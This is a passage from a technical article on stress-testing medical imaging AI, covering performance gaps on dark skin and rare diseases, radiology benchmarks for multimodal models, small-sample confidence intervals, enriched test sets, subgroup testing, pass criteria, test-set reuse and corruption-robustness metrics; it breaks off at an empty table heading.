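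D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" when one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases but differ elsewhere. To look for it, they trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The models had the same network design, were trained on the same photographs, and differed only in the random values at the start of the final training stage. The researchers then compared them on 3,712 images from the ordinary test set and 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from training.

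The AUCs of the ten models were more spread out on the unfamiliar camera. Small samples vary more by chance, but the researchers found that the difference in sample size probably did not explain the wider spread (p = 0.007). Two of the models also gave similar probabilities of disease for the four familiar cameras and markedly different ones for the fifth. No eye doctors read the images, so the new camera's photographs may have been harder to assess, which could also make the models' results differ more. Even so, the ordinary test did not show which model would perform best on the new camera.

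The evidence on skin types is weaker. Ten models that classify skin conditions, again identical except for their random start, differed more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels many times to see how much spread chance alone would produce. The spread was clearly larger than that for only one of the four types tested, type IV with 798 images (p = 0.03). Four such tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call the finding exploratory.

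A stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to a second model trained the same way on the same data. A retrained model therefore needs a new test even if its ordinary score hasn't changed. A developer could also train ten models and keep the one that does best on the stress set, but would then need fresh cases to measure it, because picking the top scorer favours a model that was lucky on those particular images.

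Some methods try to warn users when an image is unlike the software's training data, usually by measuring how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, these methods catch extreme outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how an image was taken, which can still reduce accuracy.

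D'Amour and colleagues also apply the name "stress test" to added noise and reworded sentences, which belong to adversarial testing.

### Skin cancer on dark skin and in rare forms

Dermatology has some of the best evidence on rarity because one team collected cases with proven diagnoses and had dermatologists read them too. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled 656 photographs of biopsied skin lesions, taken at Stanford clinics between 2010 and 2020. They grouped patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest skin, to type VI, the darkest. For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), they looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age, and from the same three-year period.

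They then ran three algorithms that classify a lesion as benign or malignant. The table gives the AUC of each.

| Algorithm | Its original test | All 656 images | Common diseases only | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. At its usual threshold, it found 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. ModelDerm found 41% and 12%, respectively.

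Rare diseases account for less than half of the drop in performance. An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), defined an uncommon disease as one with an incidence below 1 in 10,000. Excluding these diseases recovered about a third of the loss for ModelDerm, a quarter for DeepDerm and a sixth for HAM 10000. Skin tone can't explain most of the rest, because the algorithms also did much worse on light skin than in their original tests.

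Several other differences probably contributed. Doctors don't biopsy lesions that are obviously harmless, so every benign lesion in the collection had looked suspicious to somebody. HAM 10000 had learned only from dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held against the skin, while clinic staff took the Stanford photographs from about six inches away, usually with a smartphone. Label errors may also have played a part, because many skin algorithms learn from diagnoses that dermatologists made by looking at a photograph. Biopsies had confirmed every cancer in HAM 10000's training data, and Daneshjou and colleagues suggest this may be why it did best overall. It still called most of the lesions benign because its threshold, which found 68% of cancers on its own test set, was far too high for the new images.

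Three dermatologists rated the quality of every image, and the team discarded 13. The ratings for light and dark skin did not differ significantly, so poor photographs do not explain the difference in AI performance between the two groups.

The same three dermatologists judged whether each lesion was malignant, and they also did worse on the unusual cases. Their AUC, by majority vote, was 0.82 on the common diseases and 0.72 on the whole collection. That drop of 0.10 is close to ModelDerm's (0.09) and DeepDerm's (0.08), which suggests that uncommon diseases are harder to judge from a photograph. The dermatologists also found fewer of the cancers on dark skin, 59% against 72% on light skin. The gap was far larger for the two algorithms, at 29 and 46 percentage points. Among common diseases alone, however, the dermatologists' gap widened to 31 points, so their judgement is not an unbiased standard.

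The team then trained DeepDerm and HAM 10000 further on the new images, which closed the gap between skin tones. DeepDerm's AUC was 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's was 0.74 and 0.77. Training methods designed to even out performance between groups had not reduced DeepDerm's gap when the team applied them to the old data. Both results suggest that missing training examples caused the gap. The extra training images came from the same clinics as the test images, though, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

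Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to measure the effects of skin tone and of unfamiliar diseases separately. They trained a network on 35,346 images, mostly of cancers and moles, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier on top of it for each new collection. These collections included the Stanford set, in which diagnoses are matched and skin tone varies, and SCIN, a set of 6,517 images dominated by conditions the network had not seen, such as eczema and infections. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for each category, was 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on SCIN, where guessing among seven categories would give 0.14. On the Stanford set, balanced accuracy differed by 0.14 between the best and worst skin-tone groups.

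The researchers' explanation is that the cancer network never learned to tell the unfamiliar diseases apart. For each image, they counted how many of the ten images that the network represented most similarly had the same diagnosis. The network beat chance by 0.42 on the kind of images it was trained on, but by only 0.06 on SCIN. DermLIP, a network trained on a wide range of skin conditions, beat chance by 0.23 on SCIN. With ten labelled examples of each category, DermLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41, compared with 0.19 for the cancer network.

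It is less clear that disease matters more than skin tone. The skin-tone figure may be too high, because the difference between the best and worst groups can never be negative and chance alone produces a gap, especially with only 55 to 77 test images in each group. The worst group was the lightest skin for one network and the darkest for another. The disease figure, a fall to 0.21, includes the effect of a different kind of picture, since the network's training images were largely dermoscopic and SCIN consists of ordinary photographs. The paper also compares a task with two possible answers to one with seven.

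Other studies have also found that the performance of skin-lesion AI varies with skin tone and with the source of the images. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found an average AUC gap of 0.07 between skin tones, with the best performance in specialist clinics and the worst on smartphones. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, reports that the winning algorithm in a 2019 international contest had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar images but 58.8% on a set chosen to reflect the variety of clinical practice. It did especially poorly on diagnoses absent from its training data.

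### Difficult radiology cases and rare diseases

The models in those studies answer one narrow question, but general-purpose AI models that accept images as well as text can offer any diagnosis, so testers have begun to give them the kind of case that radiologists use to challenge one another. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), compared five models with radiologists and trainees on 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases, each with a diagnosis that an expert should be able to make from the images. In November 2025 the team ran a new model on the same cases and published the result in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a second version from 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models.

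| Test | Cases | Radiologists | Trainees | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE, September 2025 | 50 | 83% correct | 45% correct | GPT-5, 30% correct |
| RadLE, November 2025 | Same 50 | 83% correct | 45% correct | Gemini 3.0 Pro, 57% correct |
| RadLE 2.0, 2026 | 200 | 988.7 of 2,000 points | not reported | Claude Fable 5, 758 of 2,000 points |

Fifty cases are too few to support fine comparisons. Gemini 3.0 Pro's 57% is the average of three runs through the API, which scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50. One run through the web page scored 25.5, only three points more than the trainees' 22.5. Gemini trailed the radiologists by 13 points or more on average, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

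The trainees' score shows that these cases are hard, but not all of them are rare. GPT-5 missed a case of appendicitis, one of the most common surgical emergencies. It could not locate the appendix and settled on a different bowel disorder. Gemini 3.0 Pro diagnosed the same scan correctly, finding the swollen appendix and ruling out the alternatives one by one, so neither poor images nor a rare disease explains GPT-5's error.

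The second version changed the scoring. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. If a model always answered with full confidence and was right in a share p of cases, it would therefore score

2,000 × (2p − 1).

Such a reader would expect to score 0 if right half the time and −800 if right 30% of the time. The radiologists scored 988.7, which corresponds to being right about 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 scored 758, which corresponds to 69%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of correct diagnoses among the models, nearly level with the radiologists, but did not lead on points. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Models built specially for medicine tried nearly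 every case and were often wrong with medium to high confidence. Newer models have come out since, so the gap with the radiologists may already be smaller.

Results on other difficult cases look better. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a test on 95 quiz questions from the 2024 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America and 76 from the 2023 meeting. OpenAI's o1, which is older than GPT-5, was about as accurate as two senior radiologists. The questions may have been easier than those in RadLE. Quiz cases from a large meeting can also end up online and then in a model's training data, whereas the RadLE team keeps its cases private.

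The risk that a model has already seen a test case is greatest for rare diseases. Much of what doctors know about them comes from published case reports, and a language model may have been trained on the report behind a test question. A correct answer could then come from memory, so private cases with diagnoses confirmed after the model's training ended are much better evidence. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* describes a similar problem with image models. Its classifier made no errors on a test set of MRI images labelled with rare neurological diseases. The researchers had removed identical files, but they had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring slices of one person's brain could have been in both the training and test sets. With few patients and many slices from each, a network can score perfectly by recognising individual patients.

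### Products on the market

Most of the models described so far were research models, and a commercial developer may already have corrected known faults. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues examined the chest drain problem again in a commercial product that detects up to 124 findings on chest X-rays. They compared its overall performance with its performance on patients with and without a drain, with broken or removed ribs, with air trapped under the skin, and upright or lying down. The overall AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, in which pressure builds up and can kill within minutes. The AUC in every subgroup was close enough to the overall figure for the team to call it non-inferior.

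The product probably did better partly because of its long list of findings. A model trained on separate labels for drains and pneumothorax is less likely to confuse them. But the team counted only an AUC difference above 0.05 as clinically significant. For simple pneumothorax, a subgroup with an AUC of 0.94 would have been within that limit, even though the model would be three times as likely as it was overall to rank a diseased case below a healthy one. The team also tested subgroups that doctors already knew to worry about. *Analysis of line and tube detection performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to 2,568 chest X-ray studies, checking whether a commercial model's detection of catheters, feeding tubes and breathing tubes varied with the type of tube.

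Products that screen for diabetic eye disease have also undergone subgroup tests, and one study shows how much the results depend on patient records. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening*, a 2023 study of a product called MONA-health, used images from an established American telemedicine service. The service had not designed its records for this purpose, and the researchers found missing data and impossible values. Of the patients in the test, 48.8% had the disease, far more than in ordinary screening. Wrong records put some patients in the wrong subgroup, which tends to make subgroups look more alike than they are and can hide differences in how well a product works for each.

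## How many rare cases a test needs, and what counts as a pass

Several findings on unusual patients come from a few dozen cases, such as the hip fracture model's 38 subtle fractures. A maker has to know how much chance could have affected results from so few cases before it can pass or fail the software. It then needs a pass mark that can be tested with the cases available.

### Intervals for small counts

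If nodule software finds 27 of 30 carcinoids, its sensitivity on these cases is 90%, but another 30 would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 out of 100 samples.

The best-known formula, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n the number of cases. For 27 of 30 it gives 79% to 101%, although no sensitivity can exceed 100%. For 30 of 30 it gives 100% to 100%, as if 30 cases left no doubt at all. The Wilson interval has neither fault. It contains every true sensitivity p for which

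|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The right-hand side uses the scatter expected at each candidate value p rather than at the observed value. For 27 of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%.

The choice of formula matters mainly in small samples. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, took the outputs of 19 models on 12 image classification tasks, simulated thousands of test sets of each size, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 10 cases, the Wilson interval did so about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random redraws of the test cases. The difference was negligible above 25 cases. The Wald interval did poorly, and the so-called exact interval was wider than necessary. No formula can make up for too few cases, since the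 typical interval was about 50 percentage points wide with 10 cases, and narrowing it to 10 points required about 250 cases.

If the software misses none of n cases, the highest plausible miss rate is about 3/n. When the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no miss in n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no complications. Software that detects all 30 carcinoids in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

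| Rare cancers tested | 95% interval if the software finds 90% | Highest plausible miss rate if it finds all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 26% |
| 30 | 74–97% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 83–94% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 86–93% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 0.3% |

Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without a miss, or about 473 if the software misses one. Even software with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. Collecting 300 cases of a finding present in 1 scan in 10,000 would take about 3 million consecutive scans. The cases must also come from different patients. Thirty nodules in 12 people carry less information than 30 nodules in 30 people, because a feature that hides one nodule in a patient may hide the others too.

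### Adding rare cases on purpose

Nobody reads 3 million scans for one test, so makers enrich the set by adding rare cases beyond their natural share. They can still estimate sensitivity because it concerns only the diseased cases. Software that scores each scan separately gives a carcinoid the same score regardless of the other scans in the set.

Predictive values do change. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease:

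PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 95% in a test set where half the cases are cancers. It falls to 15% in a screening population with 1% prevalence, and to 0.2% for a finding present in 1 scan in 10,000. The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), nonbinding guidance on software that marks abnormalities in radiology images, notes that correcting a predictive value requires an estimate of prevalence from outside the study.

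The correction gives each case a weight equal to its group's share in the clinic divided by its share in the test. Suppose a test has 500 cancers, of which the software flags 450, and 500 healthy scans, of which it flags 25. At 1% prevalence, each cancer gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each healthy scan 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The flags then count as 9 true and 49.5 false, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 9/58.5, or 15%. This estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on only 25 false alarms. The 95% Wilson interval for 25 of 500 is 3.4% to 7.3%, and that range alone puts the PPV anywhere from 21% to 11%.

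The same weighting works for rare subtypes. In the earlier example of 980 common cancers and 20 rare ones, the software found half of the rare ones, with an interval of 30% to 70%. If the maker collects 180 more rare cancers and the software again finds half, the interval narrows to 43% to 57%. The pooled sensitivity drops to 87%, but only because rare cancers now make up a larger share of the test set. Weighting them back to their natural 2% returns it to 94.1%.

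Weighting can't correct for a biased choice of cases. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Triage Score for Medication-Related Osteonecrosis* describes a score for predicting a jaw complication after tooth extraction, built on a sample in which 52.1% of patients had the complication. In the top risk group 83.5% had it, a share that would be far lower in ordinary practice. According to the paper, AUC and sensitivity are more stable but still open to spectrum bias, since the sample compared confirmed cases with clear controls and left out many of the uncertain cases in between. The FDA also advises against enriching a set with cases chosen by the device's own performance, such as its past misses, and no prevalence figure can correct for that choice.

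### Testing many subgroups at once

Testing 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of flagging at least one, even if the software works equally well in all 20. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a subgroup is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.0025. Holm's version applies that limit only to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/19 to the next, and so on until one fails. It also keeps the chance of any false flag to at most 5%, and it detects at least as many real differences.

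Testing 20 subgroups takes 190 comparisons if each is compared with every other, but only 20 if each is compared with all the rest combined. Bissoto and colleagues compared each of their X-ray groups with all remaining images and applied a Bonferroni correction. The software toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) uses Holm's correction and a narrower comparison group. For example, it compares women under 25 with men of 25 and over, leaving out older women and younger men. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results, because the correction then accounts for only the chosen tests. In their skin lesion example, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups but AUC did not, apparently because cancer was more common in some subgroups.

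Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real failures harder to detect. If sensitivity is 95% overall and 80% in a subgroup, a test needs roughly 26 diseased cases from that subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and roughly 44 after correcting for 20 subgroups. Many subgroups are too small even without the correction. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two kinds of clinical prediction model, and 57 of its 156 subgroups had enough patients for an adequate test. Three quarters of the subgroups defined by one feature were large enough, but none of those defined by three were.

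The Bonferroni correction reduces the chance of wrongly failing sound software, but a stress test exists mainly to avoid passing faulty software. A regulator can reverse the burden of proof and require the maker to show that every subgroup meets the pass mark. No correction is then necessary, because faulty software would have to be lucky in its worst subgroup to pass. This requirement also makes it harder for good software to pass. Software with a 90% chance of passing in each of 20 independent subgroups would pass in all of them only 12% of the time.

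### Borrowing strength

Statisticians can estimate sensitivity more precisely in small subgroups by assuming that the subgroups resemble one another. In a hierarchical model, the software's true sensitivity for each tumour type varies around a common average. The model estimates the average and the variation together, then pulls each type's result towards the average, most strongly for types with few cases. Suppose the software finds 3 of 7 carcinoids (43%) and about 90% of other rare tumours. If the model gives the average as much weight as 20 cases, the carcinoid estimate becomes (3 + 18)/(7 + 20), or 78%.

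The gain in apparent precision can be large. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) analyses response rates in ten disease subtypes under a model that treats them all as similar. Each subtype's estimate carried as much information as 54 to 78 patients would alone, several times the number it actually had. Other methods borrow information more selectively. *Model-based metrics* (2021) fits a model of the software's scores across all patients and derives each subgroup's performance from it. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy and Dudík (2024) used regression to estimate performance in very small overlapping groups and found this considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately.

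All of these gains depend on the subgroups being alike. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school test data, found that borrowing heavily from a source that differed from the target group increased the error. Using the data to identify which groups are alike does not fully solve the problem. *Overlapping Indices for Dynamic Information Borrowing in Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2023) applies such methods to a drug trial in ten types of sarcoma with 2 to 29 patients each. One method put four types in the group that responded better, and another put only two of those four there.

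The risk is serious in a stress test, because the tester is looking for tumour types that the software handles unusually badly, and borrowing makes them look ordinary. In the carcinoid example, the adjusted figure of 78% might be the better estimate if the poor result was bad luck, but it hides the failure if carcinoids really are different. A maker that borrows strength should therefore print the raw result, "3 of 7", next to the adjusted figure.

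### Four ways to define a pass

An acceptance criterion is the result, set before testing, that a device must reach to pass. The simplest is a minimum score, such as a sensitivity of 80% on rare cancers. A device's chance of passing depends heavily on whether the minimum applies to the observed sensitivity or to the lower limit of its confidence interval. A device that finds 27 of 30 cancers passes on its observed sensitivity of 90% but fails on its lower limit of 74%. If the observed sensitivity is enough, a device with a true sensitivity of 70% has a 16% chance of passing a test of 30 cases. If the lower limit must reach 80%, a device has to find 29 of the 30, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% has only an 18% chance of passing. With 100 cases, that chance rises to 80%.

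Sensitivity on a stress set depends on how hard the chosen cases are, so 80% might be excellent on one set and poor on another, however many cases each contains. A fixed pass threshold makes most sense when all products are tested on the same cases, or when doctors can say what miss rate would make the tool unsafe.

Defining a pass as a maximum drop from the main test set avoids choosing an absolute score. For example, sensitivity on rare cancers might be allowed to be at most 10 points lower than on common ones. But software that scores 70% on the main set and 65% on the stress set would then pass, while software that scores 97% and 85% would fail despite being better on both. The rule can also fail software because the rare cases are hard for everyone. On the skin photographs described earlier, the dermatologists' AUC fell about as much as the algorithms' did when rare diseases were included.

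The drop is the difference between two detection rates, and chance affects both. If the software finds 931 of 980 common cancers and 27 of 30 rare ones, the observed drop is 5 points, but the interval runs from a 2-point gain to a 21-point loss. A maker could truthfully report "no significant drop", and a smaller stress set would make that result more likely. The criterion should instead require the largest loss in the interval to be below the limit. Very tight limits are impractical because they require so many cases. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), demonstrating a difference of one percentage point in accuracy takes at least eight times the median test set of 500 images.

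Comparing the software with clinicians on the same cases accounts for how difficult the cases are. In a non-inferiority test, the maker sets a margin, say 10 percentage points, and has to show that the software's sensitivity falls short of the clinicians' by less than that. Using the same cases also reduces the number needed, because only the cases on which the two disagree affect the difference. Suppose that among 100 rare cancers both find 78, only the software finds 7, only the clinicians find 9, and both miss 6. The software trails by 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference reaches down to −9.8, just inside the margin. With the same sensitivities on two separate groups of 100 patients, the interval would reach −11.6 and the software would fail.

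Clinicians, unlike software, change their behaviour when a test set is enriched with rare cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 mammograms from routine Swedish screening, half of them from women with a cancer diagnosis within two years, and had other radiologists read them again.

| Reader | Cancers flagged | Healthy women cleared |
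|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, routine screening | 64% | 96% |
| Study radiologists, half the cases cancers | 84% | 67% |
| AI product alone | 69% | 96% |

On sensitivity alone, the software beats the original radiologists by 5 points and trails the study radiologists by 15, so whether it passes depends on which group it is compared with. The researchers think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to flag it. They were also different people, without access to earlier images, which may explain part of the gap. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reduces that problem. In that study, researchers slipped 100 cases into routine screening, where about 1% of women had cancer. Nine months later, six of the same 14 radiologists read all 100 cases as a set, and half of them had cancer. The radiologists missed more of the cancers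 when cancer was rare.

Some studies tell the clinicians reading the images about the enrichment, as *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* did with 129 malignant and 129 benign lesions. The clinicians then don't have to guess the proportion, but the test still doesn't reproduce clinical conditions. A better safeguard is to compare sensitivity and specificity together. The FDA recommends that the primary analysis include a measure based on the whole curve showing the trade-off between the two, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary measures. Even then, matching clinicians is a low bar where they perform poorly.

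The last option is to set no threshold and use the stress test only to describe limits. The maker reports "found 27 of 30 carcinoids, interval 74–97%" without a pass or fail. This suits groups with seven or twelve cases, where passing a threshold would depend mostly on luck, and it removes the incentive to fill the set with easy cases. Similarly, for subgroups in general, the FDA wants estimates and intervals for the important ones, but statistical power only for those the maker makes a claim about. The drawback of having no threshold is that a terrible result has no automatic consequence. A reasonable compromise is to set a threshold for the few failures that could kill, collect enough cases to test it, and only describe the results for everything else.

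### After a failure

In the dermatology study, more training data closed the performance gap between skin tones. Developers can similarly train on adversarial examples to address failures on altered inputs. After retraining, they have to repeat the main test as well as the stress test, in case the model got better on carcinoids but worse on common cancers.

A maker can narrow the software's intended use to exclude patients it does poorly on, but only by features known before the software runs. Choosing the exclusion after seeing the test results can inflate the score. Suppose the software finds 24 of 30 cancers (80%), and five of the 30 patients have lung fibrosis, including four of the six whose cancers it missed. Excluding patients with fibrosis raises the score to 23 of 25, or 92%. Fibrosis may be the cause of those misses, but a maker that searches through enough features will find one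 that happens to be common among the missed cases. The narrower claim needs to be tested on new patients.

Chinese rules require warnings about some of the software's limits. A warning costs the maker little, but it works only if doctors distrust the software at the right moment. In the Swedish study, radiologists who reread the mammograms with the AI's marks found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found before. A sentence in the manual about reduced sensitivity to rare tumours seems unlikely to prevent such losses, because nobody knows a tumour is rare until it is diagnosed.

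The software can also abstain, passing cases it can't judge to a doctor. Testers then have to report how often it abstains as well as how often it is right. If it declines 12 of 30 rare cancers and finds 17 of the other 18, its sensitivity on accepted cases is 94%, but it misses one cancer and doctors must read 12 scans without help. Software that answered only the easiest three cases could score 100%. Testers can guard against this by fixing the share of cases the software must accept. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) does so for systems that work through patient records, comparing pass rates on, for example, the top half of cases. Abstention helps least when the software is confidently wrong, as it may be with a carcinoid that resembles a blood vessel.

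### Why a repaired model needs new cases

Developers usually start a repair from the scans the software missed in the stress set. Once they have studied a scan, it no longer shows how the software handles unfamiliar patients. If the score then rises from 24 to 29 out of 30, the software may have really improved or may only fit those few scans better, and there is no way to tell which from this set.

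Reusing test cases can lead to worse models being approved, even if the developer learns only whether each version passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes to a model, all tested on the same 100 cases, and learned only whether each had passed. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer kept whatever passed and pushed further in that direction. In 75% of runs, the procedure approved at least one worse version. By the end, it indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

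Experience with public benchmarks is more reassuring. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for two heavily used collections of everyday photographs. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but those that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, and years of reuse had caused little or no overfitting. But those benchmarks contain 10,000 test images or more, while a stress set may contain 30. Feng and colleagues also simulated a worst case, in which a developer actively tries to exploit the test.

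Statistical methods can make limited reuse of a test set safe, though they have drawbacks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a way to answer repeated questions about a test set without revealing too much of it, but according to Feng and colleagues such methods need very large sets. Their own approach gives only yes-or-no answers and applies a stricter p-value limit to each. Because each answer can influence the next change, a plain Bonferroni correction has to account for every possible sequence of answers, which for 15 changes means 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 tests. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good changes, that correction approved two changes on average, while their best method, which accounts for how similar successive versions are, approved 5.5.

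The FDA discourages reusing test cases when the algorithm has been retrained. For makers who want to do so, it recommends drawing each test set at random from a growing database, capping how many times a case can be used, keeping developers away from the cases, and logging every access. It also recommends reporting results separately for previously used and unused cases. Better performance on the used cases suggests that the software has become tuned to them.

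When a disease is rare, a developer may be unable to collect a second set of cases, so it has to divide the ones it has before the first test. With 60 carcinoids, it could use 30 to find and repair faults and set aside 30 for one final test. Each estimate then rests on half as many cases, but a wide confidence interval around an unbiased estimate is more useful than a narrow one around a score from cases already used to repair the model.

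## Noise, artefacts and scanner changes: testing with realistic perturbations

Rare cases are in short supply, but a developer can make as many altered copies of ordinary scans as it needs. If software finds 95% of the nodules on a set of scans and 80% on noisier copies of the same scans, the noise caused the drop, because the patients and their nodules are the same. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test of this kind using everyday photographs, and medical researchers have since copied its design. The test measures average accuracy over changes that commonly occur, unlike adversarial tests, which use an algorithm to search for the most harmful small change.

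### From a list of changes to a curve

The tester first finds out how much each setting varies in practice. *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening*, a worldwide survey, reports slices between 0.625 and 1.50 mm thick and a wide variety of reconstruction kernels, the filters a scanner applies when it turns raw measurements into an image. Soft kernels smooth away noise and fine detail, while sharp ones bring out both. A test of screening software therefore needs several kernels, but needs 5 mm slices only if hospitals will also run the software on routine chest scans.

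The tester then applies each change at several strengths, usually five. For CT dose, the scale can be physical, such as 50%, 25% and 10% of the usual dose. Many other changes have no natural unit, so *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) grades them by structural similarity, a score of how alike two images are, where identical images score 1. The score is 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level and 0.50–0.59 at the harshest.

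Images with the same similarity score can differ in how much medical information they have lost. With pixels 0.7 mm wide, a 4 mm nodule covers about 26 of the 262,144 pixels in a CT slice, so erasing only the nodule would hardly lower the score. Conversely, *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques in mitigating differences in CT* (Yadav, Welland and colleagues, 2025) compared screening scans with simulated versions at a tenth of the dose and with a sharper kernel. The similarity was only 0.22, far below Cui's harshest level, although the anatomy was identical.

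Next, radiologists should read a sample of the altered images without seeing the originals, to check that the diagnosis still holds. The tester then runs the software and plots its performance against severity. The shape of the curve matters as much as the average. If performance holds steady for three levels and then drops sharply, the instructions should limit use to images less degraded than the fourth level.

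### Scoring the loss

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop:

drop = accuracy on the original images − accuracy on the altered images.

Some changes are hard for every model, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a fixed baseline model. If E(c,s) is the model's error rate under change c at severity s, and B(c,s) is the baseline's, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [B(c,1) + … + B(c,5)].

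The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over all the changes. A relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so that only the loss counts:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(c,s) − E(clean)] / Σ [B(c,s) − B(clean)].

Here are some made-up error rates for one change, such as added noise:

| Model | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
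| Baseline | 20% | 22% | 24% | 28% | 34% | 42% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 10% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 24% | 32% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 25% | 25% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 28% | 0.88 | 0.14 |

Model A has the lowest corruption error, but it loses as much accuracy to noise as the baseline does. Model B loses little accuracy to noise, but it makes fewer errors than A only at level 5, the most severe. If 95% of a hospital's scans are clean and 5% are at level 5, A makes errors on 11% of scans and B on 25%. Corruption error weights all five noise levels equally, so buyers should compare the models' error rates at the noise levels their own scanners produce.

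The flip rate, or share of answers that change, can be higher than the accuracy drop. Suppose model A gets 10 of 100 scans wrong when they are clean and 18 wrong at level 3. If noise spoils 11 correct answers and fixes 3 wrong ones, accuracy drops by 8 points, but 14% of the answers change. Doctors who scanned the same patients twice would notice all 14 changes. Because noise is random, the tester should also make several noisy copies of each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich use sequences of more than 30 frames per photograph.

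A detector's score on unaltered scans depends on which nodules are counted. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity in CT Lung Nodule* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 84.8% for a nodule detector on 154 scans, counting only nodules that all four radiologists had marked. An earlier analysis, which required three radiologists, gave 78.2%. That difference is as large as the effect of many perturbations, so scores on clean and altered scans must use the same rule for counting nodules.

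### What varies in each kind of data

| Data | Change in practice | Simple imitation | Closer imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
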